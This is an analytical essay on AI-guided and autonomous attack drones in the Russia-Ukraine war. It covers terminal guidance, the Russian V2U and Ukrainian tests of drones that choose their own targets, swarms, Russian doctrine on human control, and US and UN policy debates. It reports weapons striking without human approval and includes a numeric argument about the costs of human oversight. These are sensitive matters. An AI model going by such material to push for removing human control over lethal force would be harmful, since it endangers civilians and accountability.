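According to CSIS, target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. Makers attach a module with a chip, and sometimes a camera, to an ordinary FPV drone. The module marks objects in the video and keeps the drone on target after the pilot has locked on. WhoWhatWhy reported in August 2025 that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a system that can tell a truck from a tank or a decoy.

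These tools spread quickly. Ukraine said that drones in its 2025 attack on Russian aircraft used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* also cited the Institute for the Study of War as saying that neither side yet had AI drones at scale. In January 2026, Charter 97's *NYT* described drones that finish an attack without a pilot as increasingly common at the front. By July, Trench Art was reporting that autonomous drones were "pummeling Russian supply lines".

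Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their targets, possibly before Russia did. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that in mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near the town of Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and inferred from the aftermath that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck," according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes, and Kokhanovskyy has a reason to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do.

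The tests in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, are better sourced. Fedorov, the former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks. As a former minister, Fedorov is a good source on whether the tests took place, but his statement doesn't show how well the drones distinguished soldiers from civilians.

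The two countries are hard to compare because the evidence for each is so different. Ukraine takes Russian drones apart and publishes what it finds, while its own most advanced drones are known mainly from Ukrainian accounts. On the public evidence, Russia has gone further, with two types of drone that apparently choose targets and one attack that killed people. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine was two years ahead of the Zaporizhzhia strike.

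Both countries expect their weapons to become more autonomous. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed in July, started the "Army of Robots" project in September to replace people at the front.

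### What counts as fully autonomous

In April 2026 CSIS wrote that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U. Later that year *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, said no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and Russia had come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U.

The two statements are consistent because they are based on different standards of autonomy. The V2U counts as fully autonomous because it flies, finds a target and attacks with no operator involved after launch. With end-to-end autonomy, a person would only give the drone a goal, such as stopping supplies from reaching a village, and the drone would plan its own route, find suitable targets and choose how to strike them. V2U crews still appear to plan the mission before launch, but the drone would meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system,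 which doesn't require a weapon to plan its own mission.

Bendett stayed close to his 2023 position for at least two years. In May 2025 he said of Russia's AI drones, "These are not autonomous UAVs." He explained that an operator still had to direct the drone and approve the target before it could finish the attack alone. That was true of most Russian drones, but he said it in the same month as the V2U attack that CSIS later described. He added that the real data was probably classified. In the interview with Jacobsen, he acknowledged that both sides had made limited use of drones that carry out parts of a mission themselves, and said Ukrainian operators worried about how poorly AI adapts to small, rapid changes on the battlefield. Jamming gives armies a reason to remove the pilot, but decoys, netting and constantly changing tactics make the pilot hard to replace.

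### Swarms

Bendett expected groups of piloted drones to develop into autonomous swarms but gave no date. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, had been promoting the idea since 2021 with plans for a large uncrewed aircraft that would direct up to ten small ones. The aircraft was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS found no public evidence that any such swarm had reached the front, and the Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to hadn't seen one.

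The V2U comes closer to a true swarm. Six or seven fly in formation, and CSIS guesses that painted markings on their wings let each drone recognise the others by camera. When air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly take evasive action and regroup. CSIS compares this to a flock of birds, but a true swarm would also divide up its targets. The drones at Zaporizhzhia weren't transmitting, so they couldn't have shared data by radio, and six drones with the same program could have arrived together without coordination.

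Reports of swarms also need care because people use the word for any large group of drones. In 2025 Bendett said that Russian "swarms" almost always had at least one operator behind each drone. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) credits Ukraine with using "swarming" to retake territory. But in September 2026 former CIA director David Petraeus still described swarms as something both sides were racing to build (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). One difficulty, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, is that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong but not when a whole swarm does. Designers therefore have to plan for lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads in advance. Bendett was right about the direction of development, but more than three years later his forecast has not come true.

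### Is AI still only an enabler?

Bendett was describing an infantry war when he called AI "an enabler", and that description is now out of date. Drones now fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Bendett has changed his account accordingly. In 2025 he called drones "absolutely paramount" and said they were in many ways replacing artillery shells, and CNAS titled a 2026 interview with him *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line*.

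But the 80 percent figure counts drones, and CSIS doesn't say how many of them used AI. Most still have a pilot, and armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only after a person has chosen the target. CIA Director John Ratcliffe made a much stronger claim for AI in July 2026, saying that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average Russian recruit's survival time on the battlefield to 20 to 30 minutes (Dubovyk, 2026, *CIA Director*). Even if the number is right, it doesn't measure how much of the killing was due to AI, because piloted drones, mines and artillery threaten the same soldiers. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives drones part of the credit for Ukraine's better results, but gives more to how the army now combines them with infantry and artillery.

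"Enabler" therefore still describes most of what AI does in these weapons, but it doesn't fit the V2U at all, and it understates the role of terminal guidance. If software makes a drone hit a target that jamming would have made it miss, the software has done more than supply analysis to a human operator.

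## What has the war meant for Russian doctrine and for human control?

Russia has sent drones into combat that have no link to an operator, although its defence ministry says that people make the final decisions. Bendett had found support for both approaches in Russian military writing. Some writers treat AI as an aid that gathers and sorts information for a commander, who then decides. Others expect robots to replace human fighters. They often quote the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. He said in 2020 that robots would eventually replace soldiers because they can act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

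### The Russian debate

According to Bendett's Azure Forum paper of May 2023, ministry officials insisted that a human commander always makes the final decision. But Russian military thinkers expected an "intellectualization" of weapons that would leave people to watch the battlefield, review robots' decisions and monitor attack orders. In American terms, the person would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

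Some in the ministry doubted that a machine could replace a commander. They argued that a neural network learns from official manuals and examples chosen by experts, so it will miss risky or inventive solutions that no manual contains. A commander, they said, draws on a lifetime of experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle". This is a reasonable argument against letting software plan a battle, but a weaker one against using a drone to look for trucks, which doesn't require a commander's imagination. The drone can also fail, though, when it encounters something that wasn't in its training images.

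In the Azure Forum paper, Bendett left the disagreement open and added his own worry that combat might become too fast for a human operator to make the correct final decision. His May 2024 CNAS report put the two ideas in sequence: Russian military thinking kept humans "firmly in the loop" in the near term and expected technology to replace them in the long term. The report's summary gives no date for the change, which makes the forecast hard to test.

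He had also become more willing to credit Russia with some progress. In the 2024 report he wrote that the military was giving loitering munitions, other drones and certain ground robots new capabilities, including AI, though he still had trouble confirming their use in Ukraine.

The ministry adopted a written policy, a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI, on 26 July 2022, and Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023. This is almost certainly the document that the Azure Forum paper describes as enshrining human control over "many aspects" of military AI. Because the paper's description is "many" rather than "all" aspects, the policy may leave room for weapons that choose their own targets.

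### The AI department, sanctions and China

In September 2022 the ministry opened an Artificial Intelligence Department to coordinate research and purchasing. Bendett compares it to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and sees it as an example of Russia borrowing American practice. Russian officials had reason to watch the United States closely because they believed leading countries saw AI as a "means of achieving global domination". Bendett's 2023 pieces describe the department's duties but don't name anything it had produced. The department was less than a year old, and much of its work was probably secret.

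Russia was short of AI specialists before the invasion, and many programmers left the country afterwards. Sanctions also cut it off from established suppliers. The government responded with a policy of "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on imports. Its national AI strategy, updated in February 2024, aims for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, according to CSIS. It also aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop. The many American chips found in captured drones suggest that Russia still depends on imports.

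Bendett wrote in 2023 that Moscow was looking to Beijing for high-tech military cooperation, and in 2024 he predicted that Russia would rely on China for AI technology and policy. Russia has since benefited from China in ways that require little cooperation between governments. Restricted Western chips reach Russia mainly through China, and Russian developers use the Chinese language models Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download. Chinese companies made less than a tenth of the AI-related parts that CSIS counted in captured drones. That count doesn't cover help with training, research or factory equipment, so it doesn't refute Bendett's prediction.

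### From one command system to smaller tools

Before the war, the ministry's main plan for digital command was the Automated Command and Control System. It was supposed to connect every sensor, headquarters and weapon, so that commanders could receive information and send orders with almost no delay. Work began in the early 2000s. The ministry wrote standards for terms, equipment and data, and in 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, for its command software.

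The Unified Tactical-Level Control System was reportedly used in a large exercise in 2016 and in production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and weak protection against jamming. CSIS blames these problems more on organisation than on technology. The state institutes that build such systems first survey their future users, often with paper questionnaires, and several organisations share responsibility for the answers. As a result, developers often start with incomplete information about what units need.

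The war pushed the ministry to put more effort into software for particular jobs, such as Glaz and Groza, which direct artillery, but it hasn't given up the larger ambition. In April 2025 President Putin told the commission that oversees the arms industry to prioritise putting "protected" Russian AI into automated command systems, and in September the ministry convened a council to plan one system for managing drones. Bendett was right that the ministry wanted to centralise its work on AI, but much of what soldiers used came from volunteers and civilian engineers.

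The AI in these tools is often based on foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download. A Russian team can copy such a model to its own computers, train it further on Russian data and run it on a closed network. The original developer can't switch it off or see how the team uses it. This saves Russia the cost of building a large model from scratch and makes sanctions less effective. CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between big Russian technology companies and the ministry, and thinks civilian engineers are more likely to adapt the models informally.

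Russian specialists rate their computer vision as field-tested but their text analysis as early research. Drones produce a lot of video, and a strike soon shows whether the software recognised the target. Military documents are harder because the software has to follow context and intent, and the armed forces have no language tool certified for secure use. The gap matters to Russian staffs because, according to Russian research that CSIS cites, commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time preparing, presenting and getting approval for documents.

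The technology for replacing people, which Bendett's 2024 report places later as a "long-term" goal, was closer to ready than much of the technology for helping them decide. An AI adviser to a commander has to read orders and reports, which Russian software does poorly. A drone that hunts for vehicles mainly needs computer vision, which is Russia's strong point.

### Written doctrine and drones without a link

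In the doctrine that CSIS describes, an AI component of the command system estimates how far and how fast troops will advance and how many they will lose, then suggests courses of action. The commander chooses one and remains responsible for it. This rule applies to decisions at headquarters and offers little guidance on who chooses a drone's targets.

A Russian officer could argue that even a V2U without communication equipment complied with the policy, because a person chose the area and ordered the launch. But on that reading, human control applies to sending the weapon, and nobody has to see the target. The ministry may have accepted this meaning, made an exception, or let engineers go beyond what the rules allowed. Russia doesn't acknowledge the V2U, so outsiders can't tell which.

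In his CNAS report, Bendett argued that the further Russia believes it has fallen behind in technology, the more vulnerable it may feel and the more risk it may accept in using AI. According to CSIS, a more immediate cause is that jamming, lost satellite navigation and the rapid destruction of equipment made independent drones useful. Both explanations may be true, but jamming better explains why Ukraine has tested similar drones.

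Neither explanation depends on the 2020 claim that robots would be more selective than people. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for a propane tank at a petrol station. One attack can't show how selective such drones are in general, but this one gives some reason to doubt the claim.

### Should a person approve every strike?

Bendett called a "human-centric approach" essential to the West's ethical use of AI. He didn't give the full argument, but an example with invented numbers shows part of it. Suppose a group of drones sees 40 military and 360 civilian vehicles in a week. The software correctly flags 36 of the military vehicles (90 percent) and wrongly flags 18 of the civilian ones (5 percent). If the drones attack every flagged vehicle, a third of the vehicles they hit are civilian. If an operator checks each flagged vehicle first and catches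 two thirds of the mistakes, the drones hit 36 military vehicles and 6 civilian ones.

A person can also answer for the decision, and can notice things the software was not trained to detect, such as a white flag. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, made a military argument for safeguards in a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an enemy who knew this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

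The best reply is that a rule requiring approval puts the army that follows it at a disadvantage. If jamming cuts the link in half of the cases above before the operator can answer, the drones hit only 18 military vehicles and 3 civilian ones. The army spares 15 civilian vehicles but lets 18 military ones escape, and some of those will go on to kill its soldiers. An operator who needs ten seconds to check an alert can also handle only six a minute. If the software raises twenty a minute, the operator must ignore most of them or approve them without really looking. An army short of soldiers also can't give every drone its own crew.

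Not all of these pressures require removing the person. With terminal guidance, the operator approves a target before the link fails, which would recover many of the 18 lost hits. One person could also approve targets for several drones that fly themselves. But neither solution works when a drone has to search for targets far beyond its radio link, as the V2U can. In those cases, an army has to give up some attacks, find a link that survives, or let the software choose. An army can therefore follow Bendett's principle with little loss of effectiveness in much of the fighting near the front, but would lose the most in attacks on moving targets deep in the enemy's rear.

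### Ukraine's position

In 2023 Bendett wrote that Ukraine had "managed to maintain" human control, although its officials were openly exploring AI for drones. The Crimea tests that Fedorov described in July 2026 went further, with software selecting the targets. Ukraine appears to treat human approval as normal practice but to be willing to relax it when it is too great a disadvantage. This is an inference from what officials have said and done, which doesn't establish what Ukraine's internal rules allow.

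### The American review

American policy was already looser than Bendett's recommendation. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, doesn't require a person to approve each strike. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's account of the 2023 update, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops and deploys it, unless the weapon is exempt.

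On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update must ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders remain personally accountable. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgment.

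The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the Pentagon may have completed one without announcing it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so part of the new policy could stay secret.

Analysts disagree about what the review should change. CSIS wants to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This addresses a real gap, because if software on a server picks the targets and each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives, an inspector who examines only the drone will find nothing autonomous about it. Just Security argues that the existing definitions need only an update.

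The Pentagon has also been in a dispute with a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, over human control. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. After that, in early 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

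### The decision in Geneva

Bendett also wanted the United States and its allies to agree on how to use AI in war, but they were far apart at the November 2026 conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. Most states favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to the AFP report *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) in The New Indian Express.

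The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. After an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, the conference agreed on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes this as a failure, while AFP's headline describes it as a start. Both descriptions are fair, since governments have agreed to work on a text but Russia or the United States can still block any rule that would ground its own drones.
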